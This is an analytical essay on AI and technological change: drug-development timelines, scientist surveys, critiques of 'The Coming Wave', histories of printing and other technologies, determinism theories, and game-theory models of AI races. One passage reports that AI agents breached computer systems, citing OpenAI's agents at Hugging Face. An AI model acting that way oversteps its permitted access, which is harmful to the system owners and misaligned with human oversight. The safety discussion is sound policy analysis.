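| Further laboratory work and first tests in people | to early 2022 | 12 months |
| Preparing and running the Phase 2a trial | to late 2024 | nearly 3 years |
| Preparing and starting Phase 3, up to the first patient's dose | to September 2026 | nearly 2 years |
| Phase 3 and approval, if things go well | to 2029 or 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

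Conventional drug discovery often takes several years, so AI probably saved a lot of time at that stage. But discovery makes up only about a seventh of the total development time, so even if AI had designed the drug overnight, patients would still have to wait until at least 2028.

Biology explains only some of the remaining delay. In Phase 2a, each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, but the stage lasted nearly three years because Insilico also had to get permission, recruit patients and analyse the results. AI may help with some of this. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that software could match patients to trials by searching their medical records. Insilico also saved time without AI when it chose to skip an intermediate trial in China and go straight to Phase 3, a decision reported in Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed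 TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

Rentosertib's Phase 2a results were encouraging but came from only 71 patients. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Phase 3 will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks. Faster computers cannot shorten that period, because the trial tests whether the drug protects people's lungs for a year.

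Even if rentosertib succeeds, one drug cannot show that AI raises the success rate of new drugs, which matters most for the cost of medicine. If it fails, AI will have helped Insilico reach a disappointing result sooner. People also cite rentosertib because it has got further than other AI-designed drugs, so it probably makes them look more successful than they usually are.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

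Surveys of scientists suggest the same thing is happening across research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

In a survey of scientists described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

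Self-reported time savings may also be inaccurate. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought the AI tools of the time had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with the tools. Scientists may judge their own time better, but Codreanu and colleagues did not run a trial comparing scientists with and without AI.

A growing backlog of untested ideas can be a good sign. Suppose a laboratory tests ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number of new ideas from ten a month to twenty. The backlog then grows by ten a month. The laboratory will discover more from the same number of experiments if AI also helps it pick the ten most promising ideas, but not if AI only adds ideas of the same quality.

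How much a field gains therefore depends on how easily its researchers can check an idea. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells. Robots can do some of this work, but James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that they are still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Amodei answers that AI will direct experiments and invent better ones, as well as analyse data. Current use is mostly more modest. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academics with a research subscription to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific use.

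### How quickly the results age

Cost curves track the price of one input, such as a genome, and cannot show whether people who buy it achieve more. A trial can show this, because it compares similar people who differ only in what they were given. DNA cost the same for both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial, so its price cannot explain any difference between them.

A trial can test only the tools available at the time. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared six months later. If the length of software tasks that AI can handle has doubled every four months since the trial ended, it has grown about fifteenfold. Nobody knows how much of that improvement carries over to laboratory work, but researchers could find out by repeating the eight-week trial with each new generation of models.

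Evidence from drug trials is even older by the time it arrives. Insilico designed rentosertib before ChatGPT existed, so the Phase 3 results will reflect the AI of about 2020. A drug designed by AI this month would not reach patients until about 2035 if its tests took as long as rentosertib's. By then, most of the decade that Amodei described to investors will have passed.

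## Comparisons with earlier general-purpose technologies

No trial can show how far AI or biotechnology will eventually reach into work, war and government, so forecasters look at earlier technologies that began with a few narrow uses and spread nearly everywhere. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar base their argument in *The Coming Wave* on such cases.

### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

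In the opening chapter of *The Coming Wave* (excerpted by Porchlight Books, 2024), Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every important technology, from ploughs to phones, has followed "a single, seemingly immutable law" by becoming cheaper and easier to use and then spreading. Carl Benz patented his car in 1886 but had sold only 1,709 by 1900. Henry Ford's Model T and the assembly line then made cars cheap, and the world now has about two billion combustion engines. Suleyman and Bhaskar attribute the pattern to demand, which pushes costs down and so creates more demand. They cite a count of 24 general-purpose technologies in human history and present AI and synthetic biology as the core of the next wave.

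Suleyman and Bhaskar expect four features to make this wave unusually hard to control. Its effects are asymmetric, because one program or one altered gene could do enormous damage. It develops very fast, since designers can test things in software before making them. In 2020, for example, an AI system sifted 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic. The technologies are also "omni-use", or usable for almost any purpose, and increasingly autonomous. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that all technology is asymmetric and omni-use to some extent. They consider only autonomy to be new in kind, and the 24 precedents are of little help in judging it because earlier technologies, such as the steam engine, did not choose their own actions.

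Suleyman and Bhaskar identify four motives that drive new technology forward: rivalry between great powers, a research culture that rewards publication, money and real needs such as food and clean energy, and the ego of inventors. They conclude that containment is "not possible in our current world". But they also think that uncontrolled spread will eventually bring a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, that governments might build a surveillance state to prevent one, and that giving up new technology would lead to stagnation and perhaps collapse. Because they find all of these outcomes unacceptable, they conclude that containment must be possible.

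This "must" expresses a need, and a need is no evidence that it can be met. The two statements are compatible mainly because "containment" means something different in each. Suleyman and Bhaskar dismiss past bans on chemical weapons and ozone-destroying gases as "not containment proper", because none of them stopped a whole wave of general-purpose technology. But the containment they propose is a set of guardrails, built in ten steps: technical safety, audits, choke points that buy time, responsible developers, reformed companies, government licensing, treaties, a culture of admitting failure, popular movements, and coherence among the other nine. Such steps might work even if nobody can stop the wave. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that it "can be slowed", at least for a while and in some areas, so their considered view is close to the weak inevitability claim.

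Suleyman has since moved further towards restraint. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he was campaigning that year for governments to license powerful AI systems. In November 2025, by then at Microsoft, he wrote in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that people would have to contain and align superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee its safety. (Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what people intend.) This September he published a code of conduct for Microsoft's models and, according to Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), called on the leading laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. In an interview quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), he said of AI that "if we can't align it we should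 not build it".

In 2023 Suleyman and Bhaskar had written that the fruit "will not be left on the tree". Asking companies to leave it there makes sense only if they can. Suleyman could still believe that some company will pick it anyway, but that is a prediction about companies, and the history of the plough is not very relevant to it. The profit motive can encourage companies to pick the fruit or to leave it, as his own employer, Microsoft, shows. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* accepts that his concern about safety is genuine, but also notes that Microsoft sells mainly to businesses, which need AI that stays under human control.

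### Where the 24 come from

Suleyman and Bhaskar credit the number to "one major study". The number and its breakdown by period match the list in *Economic Transformations* (2005), a book by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar about how the West became rich. The list begins with the domestication of plants and animals and runs through writing, iron, printing, steam and electricity to the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

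The last two entries, biotechnology and nanotechnology, fit badly with Suleyman and Bhaskar's use of the list. Biotechnology is half of their "next" wave, but the list already includes it among the earlier technologies. Nanotechnology had hardly spread in 2005, and more than a decade later the compilers still called both technologies "emerging". The list therefore contains at most 22 or 23 technologies that had spread, plus one or two forecasts.

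In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey define a general-purpose technology by six characteristics. Three are familiar: the technology must keep improving, be used across most of the economy, and lead to further inventions. It must also develop alongside a cluster of supporting technologies, as when computers help engineers design better chips. Some of the inventions it makes possible must change society, politics or the economy, and it must have no close substitutes.

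They call the boundary "a matter of degree". The computer clearly became a general-purpose technology sometime between 1950 and 1990, but nobody can name the exact year. Other scholars draw the boundary elsewhere. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships are on the list when the screw, which is part of almost every machine, is not.

The choice of boundary matters because Suleyman and Bhaskar also use the list as evidence of acceleration. They count seven general-purpose technologies in the ten thousand years up to 1000 BCE, six between 1700 and 1900, and seven in the last hundred years. That is about one every 1,400 years, then every 33, then every 14. But Bekar and his co-authors report that some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution: steam, electricity and, less certainly, computing. On that count,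 the technologies have appeared about once a century, with no visible acceleration.

### A list of successes

Wide use is part of the definition, so every established entry on the list has spread. Bekar and colleagues give hydrogen fuel cells as an example of a technology that did not qualify. Fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for general use.

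A list of technologies that spread across the whole economy doesn't show how likely a new candidate is to do the same. That depends on how many technologies looked, in their early years, as though they might. A list of 24 successes would be the same whether there had been 25 such candidates, which would give a new one excellent prospects, or 240, in which case nine in ten would fail.

The claim that nobody has ever stopped a wave of general-purpose technology has the same problem. A technology that people stopped early would not have come into general use, so it would not count as general-purpose. The claim is true by definition and would remain true however many technologies people stopped early.

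Failures can also go unnoticed in a history when they are presented as early steps towards a success. Suleyman and Bhaskar begin the story of the car with Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, whose steam-powered vehicle, built in 18th-century France, didn't spread. He appears there as a pioneer, although he would be the first of many disappointments in a history of steam-powered road vehicles.

Nanotechnology is a fairer test than most technologies on the list, because the compilers included it before they knew how it would turn out. A useful study would collect many such forecasts from old journals and government reports and check how many came true. Suleyman and Bhaskar also argue that demand overwhelms resistance, a claim that doesn't depend on counting examples. Testing it would require measuring demand before a technology spread, rather than inferring demand from the spread.

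### What the printing press did, and where

Suleyman (2025) uses printing to show that a technology can have effects far beyond what its inventor planned. Johannes Gutenberg "just wanted to make money printing Bibles", he writes in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, yet the press "catalyzed the Scientific Revolution and the Reformation".

Gutenberg was printing with metal type in the German city of Mainz by about 1450. By 1500, printers were at work in more than 200 European towns and had produced between 12 and 20 million books, more than Europe's scribes had copied in the whole century. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, printers spread his arguments across Germany. The economist Jared Rubin later used towns' distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press on the Reformation from other differences between towns. Towns closer to Mainz tended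 to get presses earlier, for reasons that had little to do with religion. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a town at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1600.

There is good evidence that printing helped the Reformation, but printing was not enough to cause one. Luther also had protectors, and Venice, the leading centre of European printing in 1500, stayed Catholic. The Church was an early customer of printers too, and Gutenberg's workshop printed indulgences.

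The link between printing and science is looser. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, nearly a century after Gutenberg. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that print made such work possible because scholars in different cities could compare identical copies and correct the errors. The historian Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were full of mistakes and piracies, and that readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and learned societies had developed ways to vouch for them. If Johns is right, those institutions did much of what people credit to the press.

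Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, and Koreans were casting metal type well before Gutenberg. Movable type did not transform either country, partly because printers there already had a good alternative in woodblocks. They carved a whole page into a block, printed as many copies as they could sell, and stored the block until more buyers came. Chinese printers also needed tens of thousands of pieces of type, while European printers could manage with a few dozen letters and signs. Most books in China's large book trade were printed from woodblocks.

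The number of characters cannot be the whole explanation. Korea's king introduced an alphabet of 28 letters in 1446, so Koreans had both an alphabet and metal type at about the time Gutenberg was starting out. But the court controlled most of the type and printed small editions for officials, and educated people went on writing in Chinese. Japanese printers took up movable type in the 1590s, but within about half a century they had largely gone back to woodblocks, which worked better for flowing handwriting and pictures, and they kept mainly to woodblocks for more than two hundred years. Japan was thus an exception to the proliferation that Bhaskar and Suleyman call "the default" in a summary of their book, *The Coming Wave*.

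By the standard of Bekar and his co-authors, movable type was a general-purpose technology in Europe, where the alternative was copying by hand, but hardly one in China, where it had a close substitute.

Gutenberg's press is also a poor precedent on its own because people choose it for what followed. Adding China, Korea and Japan corrects some of that bias, since the four cases share a technology but differ in outcome. They also help identify the causes that a good comparison needs to match. In Europe, copying books by hand was expensive, private printers could make money from a new method, and a printer banned by one ruler could move to another's territory. AI today is in a similar position because the alternative is expensive human labour, its developers are private, and governments are rivals. The comparison supports the forecast that AI will spread widely, but not any particular forecast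 of its effects.

### What the reviewers objected to

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs write in *AI's Wave* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) that professional historians would criticise the wave metaphor as simplistic. Suleyman's claim about falling costs and rising demand doesn't depend on the metaphor. But the metaphor, unlike the claim, encourages the mistaken idea that a technology affects everyone in the same way whatever they decide. Printing took different forms in China, Korea and Germany because people there made different choices.

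Mitcham and Fuchs also object to Suleyman's call for "an Apollo program" on AI and biological safety. They draw on the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. Everyone could agree on what counted as a moon landing, and the astronauts did not resist it, whereas safety involves rival companies and states that disagree about the goal. The objection is largely right, and Suleyman's later writing supports it by describing a task that people have to perform "in perpetuity", while Apollo achieved its goal in 1969. The best reply is that some of the work is engineering, such as building a reliable off switch, and that Suleyman proposes nine other steps to deal with the politics.

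In Air University's review of *The Coming Wave*, US Air Force captain Brad Worley complains that Suleyman overstates the threat and neglects the chance that people will adapt step by step. History offers some support for this criticism. The IMF points out that railways and computers aroused hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's, and it recommends caution about extreme predictions. Suleyman and Bhaskar can answer that they call each disaster unlikely but potentially huge, and that a run of false alarms is weak evidence about rare events. The review also dates from 2024, when AI mostly answered questions. Herrera reports Suleyman's observation that models can now breach computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That makes the warning about autonomy seem more plausible, but it doesn't support the warning about synthetic biology, which Worley found thinly argued.

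Worley also calls most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable", which is too sweeping because governments and companies have already taken some of them. In October 2022 the United States used the choke point that Suleyman and Bhaskar describe, restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei has promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, which would be a kind of audit. The treaties are much further off than audits, although Suleyman admits that the industry still has to find a neutral evaluator and agree on what the job involves.

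In *The Coming Wave*, a review for an American military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) accept the four features but think Suleyman relies too heavily on the nation-state. They argue that competition between states follows from "a choice we are free to make". States are free to cooperate, but one state cannot choose what its rivals do. Suleyman and Bhaskar had this difficulty in mind when they said that no government can dismiss competition.

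### Electricity, nuclear weapons or the internet

Choosing a historical precedent for AI often means choosing a policy too. General-purpose technologies spread in similar ways, but *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* emphasises that each brings a distinct benefit. Steam supplied power, for example, while the internet made communication easier. Their dangers differ at least as much. The table lists three common precedents.

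| Precedent | How AI resembles it | How AI differs | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nearly every industry can use it, after reorganising | Electricity does not pursue tasks | Product safety rules, training, wider access |
| Nuclear weapons | It could do mass harm, and the most advanced work needs scarce equipment | People can copy a finished model, and it has countless peaceful uses | Licences, inspections, treaties, control of materials |
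| The internet | It is software that spreads over existing networks | Websites mostly carry information, while AI agents act | Let people build freely and deal with harm afterwards |

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They would rather make institutions resilient than restrict who may build AI. American policy on the early internet was similarly permissive. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, which helped social media grow and made its harms harder to punish.

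The history of nuclear weapons can be used to support opposite policies. Barnett and colleagues cite it as proof that control fails, because many countries built the weapons. Suleyman and Bhaskar cite it as a rare case in which control mostly worked, and call for "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty" (quoted in Mitcham and Fuchs). Both can cite facts in support because they judge success by different standards.

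Suleyman and Bhaskar also change precedents partway through their argument, using ploughs, cars and phones to show that AI will spread, and nuclear weapons to show how people might limit it. They attribute the success of nuclear control to deliberate policy and to the weapons' great expense and complexity. Training the most advanced AI is also expensive, and by their count six companies dominate large-scale cloud computing, so the comparison is reasonable for training. It fails once a model is on the internet, because anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. A licensing system modelled on nuclear controls would therefore have to restrict models mainly before their release.

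### Reach without upheaval

Bekar and his co-authors note that computers and the internet surprised people by becoming general-purpose technologies, since their inventors had often designed them for specific tasks. These cases refute the claim that AI cannot matter much beyond its present uses. But nobody can say how likely such a wide expansion is without also counting the technologies that remained limited to their original uses.

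The same economists suggest a way to measure a technology's reach without relying on analogy. They imagine removing electricity from the world and counting the technologies that would stop working. Computers, lasers and the internet would be lost, and nothing could replace them. If AI disappeared tomorrow, many programmers and office workers would slow down, and some research would stop. But most power stations, hospitals and factories would carry on, because people still know how to run them. By this test, AI is useful in many places but indispensable in few. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year, and it would be a better guide to AI's reach than adding AI as the 25th entry on a list of general-purpose technologies.

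A technology can be indispensable without transforming society. Lasers meet all six of the compilers' criteria, and shops, hospitals and observatories depend on them. Yet they caused little of the disruption that came with steam or electricity, because they fitted into the existing economy. A supermarket that installed laser scanners could keep its building, its shelves and, for several decades, its cashiers.

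## Theories of whether technology escapes human choice

Scholars have long argued about how far machines and societies shape each other. Karl Marx gave the best-known determinist answer in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist.

### Machines in a fixed order

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) found two separate questions in Marx's remark: whether technology has to develop in a certain order, and whether a given technology imposes a certain kind of society.

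Robert Heilbroner believed that no society could reach steam power without first mastering the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity, because each stage needs knowledge and skills from the one before. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven device in antiquity, but it remained a toy. A useful steam engine needs a large iron cylinder, bored accurately enough for a piston to fit, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to get one even in the 18th century. Other industries also have to supply parts and materials, and that requires capital built up over a long time.

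This argument is convincing about what people cannot do, but having the prerequisites for an invention does not compel anyone to make it. John Wilkinson, who finally bored Watt's cylinders, had developed his method for making cannon, so the timing of Watt's engine depended partly on what armies wanted to buy. Heilbroner himself warned that it is easy to mistake what happened for what had to happen, and he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

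Heilbroner was more cautious about the kind of society a technology brings. A steam-mill needs workers who arrive at fixed hours and managers who supervise them, but the Soviet Union ran much the same machines as capitalist countries. He thought "industrial manager" would have been closer to the truth than Marx's "industrial capitalist". Japan had many women office workers and hardly any typewriters, although engineers liked to credit typewriters with bringing women into offices. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

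He also thought that technology looks most independent in societies where markets spread new machines and governments have few means of guiding them. If he was right, people could make determinism less true by building better institutions. In 1967 he believed that the free play of market forces was already declining. Many governments began deregulating their economies within about a decade, so by his theory determinism should have become truer.

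### Choices with unchosen results

The political theorist Langdon Winner thought "determinism" was perhaps the wrong word. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he suggested "technological drift" instead, because people choose to adopt machines but rarely choose, or even foresee, the way of life that follows.

One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, a community of reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the area in the 1960s for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own, because snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped staying close to the herds in winter, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and their upkeep, so they sold their animals and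 gave up herding, and a community that had been nearly equal soon had clear winners and losers.

Every family that bought a snowmobile made a choice, but the early buyers unintentionally took away everyone else's option of herding on skis, because only organised groups on snowmobiles could catch wild reindeer.

Winner also describes a "technological imperative", the idea that anyone who adopts a technology has to supply whatever it needs. Cars need roads, fuel and mechanics, and donor hearts became scarce only when surgeons learned to transplant them. A book excerpt from Mars Hill Audio introduces his related idea of "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. For example, a school might come to value only what a computer could mark.

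Winner argues that political pressure often comes too late to prevent such changes because people organise only after the effects have taken hold. This is probably too pessimistic as a general rule, since the economists who signed July's letter on AI were organising around large job losses that had not yet happened. Winner also thinks technology continues without guidance partly because people are inclined to let it, and he does not claim that machines have a will of their own.

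### Momentum and the bicycle

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that the balance between society and technology shifts as a technology ages. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), he studied electric power as a system that included companies and banks as well as generators, and that developed in response to social pressures as much as technical possibilities. People can shape a young system fairly easily. In the early 20th century, London and Chicago could buy similar equipment, but London's local politics kept dozens of small electricity suppliers in business, while a single company came to dominate Chicago.

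A large system gathers what Hughes called "technological momentum" because investors want a return, engineers have specialised skills, and other industries depend on the system. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which built plants to make ammonia under high pressure, for fertiliser and then for explosives in the First World War. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for their expertise and began making methanol, and petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, obtained a price guarantee from the Nazi government.

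Momentum makes it difficult, but not impossible, to change a technology's direction. People can change a technology most easily when it is new, which is also when they know least about its effects. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. *Momentum*, an introduction to Hughes's theory, rejects the idea that technology is fate but accepts that people "are clearly not free to make whatever they please". Hughes (1991) concluded in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that anyone who wants to direct technological change has to master politics and economics as well as engineering.

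Hughes also worked with the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who put more weight on social choices. According to *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* in The New Atlantis, the three urged scholars to see invention and design as "socially constructed", meaning that institutions, politics and culture shape them, and they in turn shape society.

Pinch and Bijker's standard example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and makers produced the high-wheeled penny-farthing. Athletic young men enjoyed its speed and danger. Many women and older men considered it unsafe, which gave designers a reason to try lower wheels and tricycles. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888, and people disagreed about its purpose. It reduced vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed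 at the tyre until riders using it began to win. The low "safety" bicycle with air tyres then displaced the penny-farthing.

Pinch and Bijker argue that the modern bicycle won because the groups that mattered came to agree on what a bicycle was for. Bicycle races show a limit to this view, because riders decided that speed counted as success, but their opinions did not determine which tyre was faster. Winner later objected that the approach tends to overlook people whom designers never consulted, and that it explains little about how a technology affects society once its design has settled.

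Most historians of technology now treat machines as social products, but Smith (1994) notes in *Does Technology Drive History?* that Marx's position has become embedded in the wider culture.

### Competition as the mechanism

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended the concept of technological determinism against its critics, who he thought used the word mainly to dismiss claims they disliked. He treated it as a family of claims that technology is more independent, or has more power to shape society, than rival theories hold. Independence and power vary separately, and combining high or low degrees of each gives four broad positions.

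| | Technology strongly shapes society | Society largely decides the effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology develops largely on its own course** | Marx's steam-mill | Amodei's view in 2024 that AI's development seems inevitable but its risks are not predetermined |
| **People steer its development** | Hughes's young power systems, which later gathered momentum | Pinch and Bijker's bicycle |

Dafoe argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, mainly because they work at different scales. A historian who follows a few bicycle workshops for ten years will find arguments, accidents and abandoned designs, while one who compares dozens of countries over two centuries will find that nearly all ended up with railways, electricity and modern armies.

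He explains the large-scale pattern through competition, in a theory he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Societies and firms try different technologies, and different ways of organising themselves around them, for many reasons. Those that become richer or stronger as a result then conquer their rivals, put them out of business or frighten them into copying. Most of the survivors end up with similar technologies, even if nobody intended this and many people disliked it.

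Firms that use a new machine can come to dominate an industry without anyone changing their mind. Suppose these firms make 10% of the industry's sales, and no other firm ever buys the machine. If the adopters' sales grow by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, they will make 90% of the sales after about 46 years. With an advantage of 50% a year this takes about 11 years, and with an advantage of 1% it takes more than 400 years.

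Dafoe's mechanism applies best over long periods and across many competitors. It also needs strong competition and a technology that strongly affects who wins. Where these conditions are missing, other factors can determine which technologies survive. Dafoe treats his theory as part of a more general one, "sociotechnical selectionism", which also covers cases like the bicycle, where the tastes of different groups of riders decided which designs survived.

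In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that over about two centuries, countries adopted new technology faster when power was spread among more rivals. They argue that leaders promote new technology to avoid attack or coercion. This gives Dafoe some support, but it also means competitive pressure varies with international politics. Because most states import their technology, the finding is mainly about adopting inventions, not about whether someone will make them.

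Competition also eliminates fewer states than it once did. Conquest has very rarely eliminated a country since 1945, so a country that falls behind usually becomes poorer or weaker but survives, whereas a company can go bankrupt within a year. Dafoe's mechanism is therefore likely to act faster on companies than on countries, and governments write many of the rules under which companies compete.

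Jedlička prefers a metaphor from the military historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to a door. People decide whether to open it, and then whether to walk through. They still have both choices when they face competition, but forgoing a technology can put them at a serious disadvantage once a rival has adopted it.

### From competition to full automation

Barnett and colleagues base their prediction of full automation on competition. They compare giving a human cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, each room still needs a person, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to nearly all work, so AI that merely assists people will lose out in the long run, and that a nation that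 rejects AI would "quickly fall far behind".

The example shows that robots could clean more rooms, but a competitive advantage also depends on cost. A cleaner who earns $20 an hour and cleans four rooms in that time costs $5 a room. A robot that cleans two rooms an hour can compete only if it costs less than $10 an hour, including repairs and the staff time spent freeing it when it gets stuck. Robots will probably get cheaper, so for work like hotel cleaning, this argument is about when they will become competitive.

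The argument is weaker for work where customers pay partly for the person, such as childcare, or where the law requires someone to take responsibility. If a doctor must approve every prescription, a hospital that dismisses its doctors loses its licence and gains no advantage. Barnett and colleagues could reply that a country with looser rules would get richer and that others would have to follow. Whether that happens depends on how large the advantage is and whether voters would accept being somewhat poorer.

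They also go from claiming that someone will create machines that can replace workers to claiming that machines will replace nearly all of them. A single company could create such machines, but replacing nearly all workers takes millions of buyers and the consent of many governments.

Some writers conclude that the "only real choice" is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. People make the same argument about dangerous AI when they say "if we don't, they will".

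### If we don't, they will

Game theory gives a way to test this reasoning. Suppose that countries A and B each have to decide whether to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system, without knowing what the other will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does best if it builds the system and the other does not.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | 1 |
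| **A builds** | 4 | 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is always better by one point, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

The stag hunt is named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. In this version, the only change to the payoffs is that A would rather both sides hold back than build alone.

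| Stag hunt | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **A builds** | 3 | 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on p, the probability that B will hold back. On average, A gets:

Hold back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Build: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability that B holds back, A does better by holding back when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, which is when p is above 50%. If A is 70% confident that B will hold back, holding back is worth 3.1 and building 2.7. At 30% confidence, holding back is worth 1.9 and building 2.3. In this game, "they will build" is a good reason to build only if it is probably true, and it can become true because each side believes it about the other.

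More players make restraint harder. Suppose one player has four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can ruin the outcome by building the technology. Each rival would have to be about 84% likely to hold back to give an even chance that all four do. With nine rivals, each would have to be about 93% likely to hold back.

The two games differ only in whether building alone is better than mutual restraint. For AI, that depends on whether the builder could control the system, how long its lead would last before others copied the system, and how much power it would gain in that time. Reliable control and a lasting lead would produce a prisoner's dilemma. The situation is closer to a stag hunt if losing control would hurt the builder as much as anyone, or if the lead would vanish within months. Governments act on their beliefs about these facts, so if they wrongly believe AI is controllable,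 they could start a race without good reason.

### Whether AI has to be an arms race

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued in 2022 that people are too quick to assume that AI is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, each side that builds loses 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10 units.

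If the chance of disaster is 50%, a side that builds alone has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, an average of −1, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the other side builds, building too gives an average of −6, and holding back gives −10. Each side therefore does best by copying the other, as in the stag hunt.

In the same model, building is always better if the probability of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each side should copy the other, and above 90% neither should build, whatever the other does. These thresholds assume that a disaster costs 10 units, or ten times the cost of a research project, but human extinction is surely worse than that. If disaster costs 100 units, the lower threshold falls to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. A worse disaster gives the two sides much more reason to hold back together but no more reason to hold back alone, because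 the model treats one builder as just as dangerous as two.

Grace noted that the median AI researcher at the time put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5–10%. If the loss is 10 units, both ends of that range make the game an arms race, but if it is 100, the two ends fall on opposite sides of the line between the two games. Grace stresses that all the payoffs are made up, and her main conclusion is only that racing is not obviously right.

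She adds that a side that works on safety instead of speed is less likely to win, but the other side may use its findings, and a rival's safe AI could be better than one's own dangerous AI. She also answers the common excuse that the United States would slow down if it did not fear China. If that is true, she argues, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Economic incentives may also be weaker than determinists assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was eventually developed, so this is better evidence that incentives can take a long time to work than that people can resist them.

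Jan Kulveit, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied to Barnett and colleagues that they overlook that civilisation could become better at acting on purpose. He argues that humanity is poorly coordinated now but could improve, and that a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its own route through the tech tree, the network of inventions that depend on earlier ones. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building machines to make human labour worthless.

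Kulveit also co-wrote a scenario of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. The scenario and the reply are compatible if the scenario describes what happens when coordination does not improve.

The usual answer to Kulveit is that rivals cannot rely on an agreement they cannot verify. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much verification they would need. Suppose that A and B each get 3 if both hold back. If A cheats, it gets 4 if B doesn't notice, but only 2 if B finds out in time to build as well. If d is the probability of discovery, cheating is worth 4 − 2d on average, which is less than 3 when d is above 50%. Inspectors would therefore have to catch cheating more than half the time, and early enough for B to respond.

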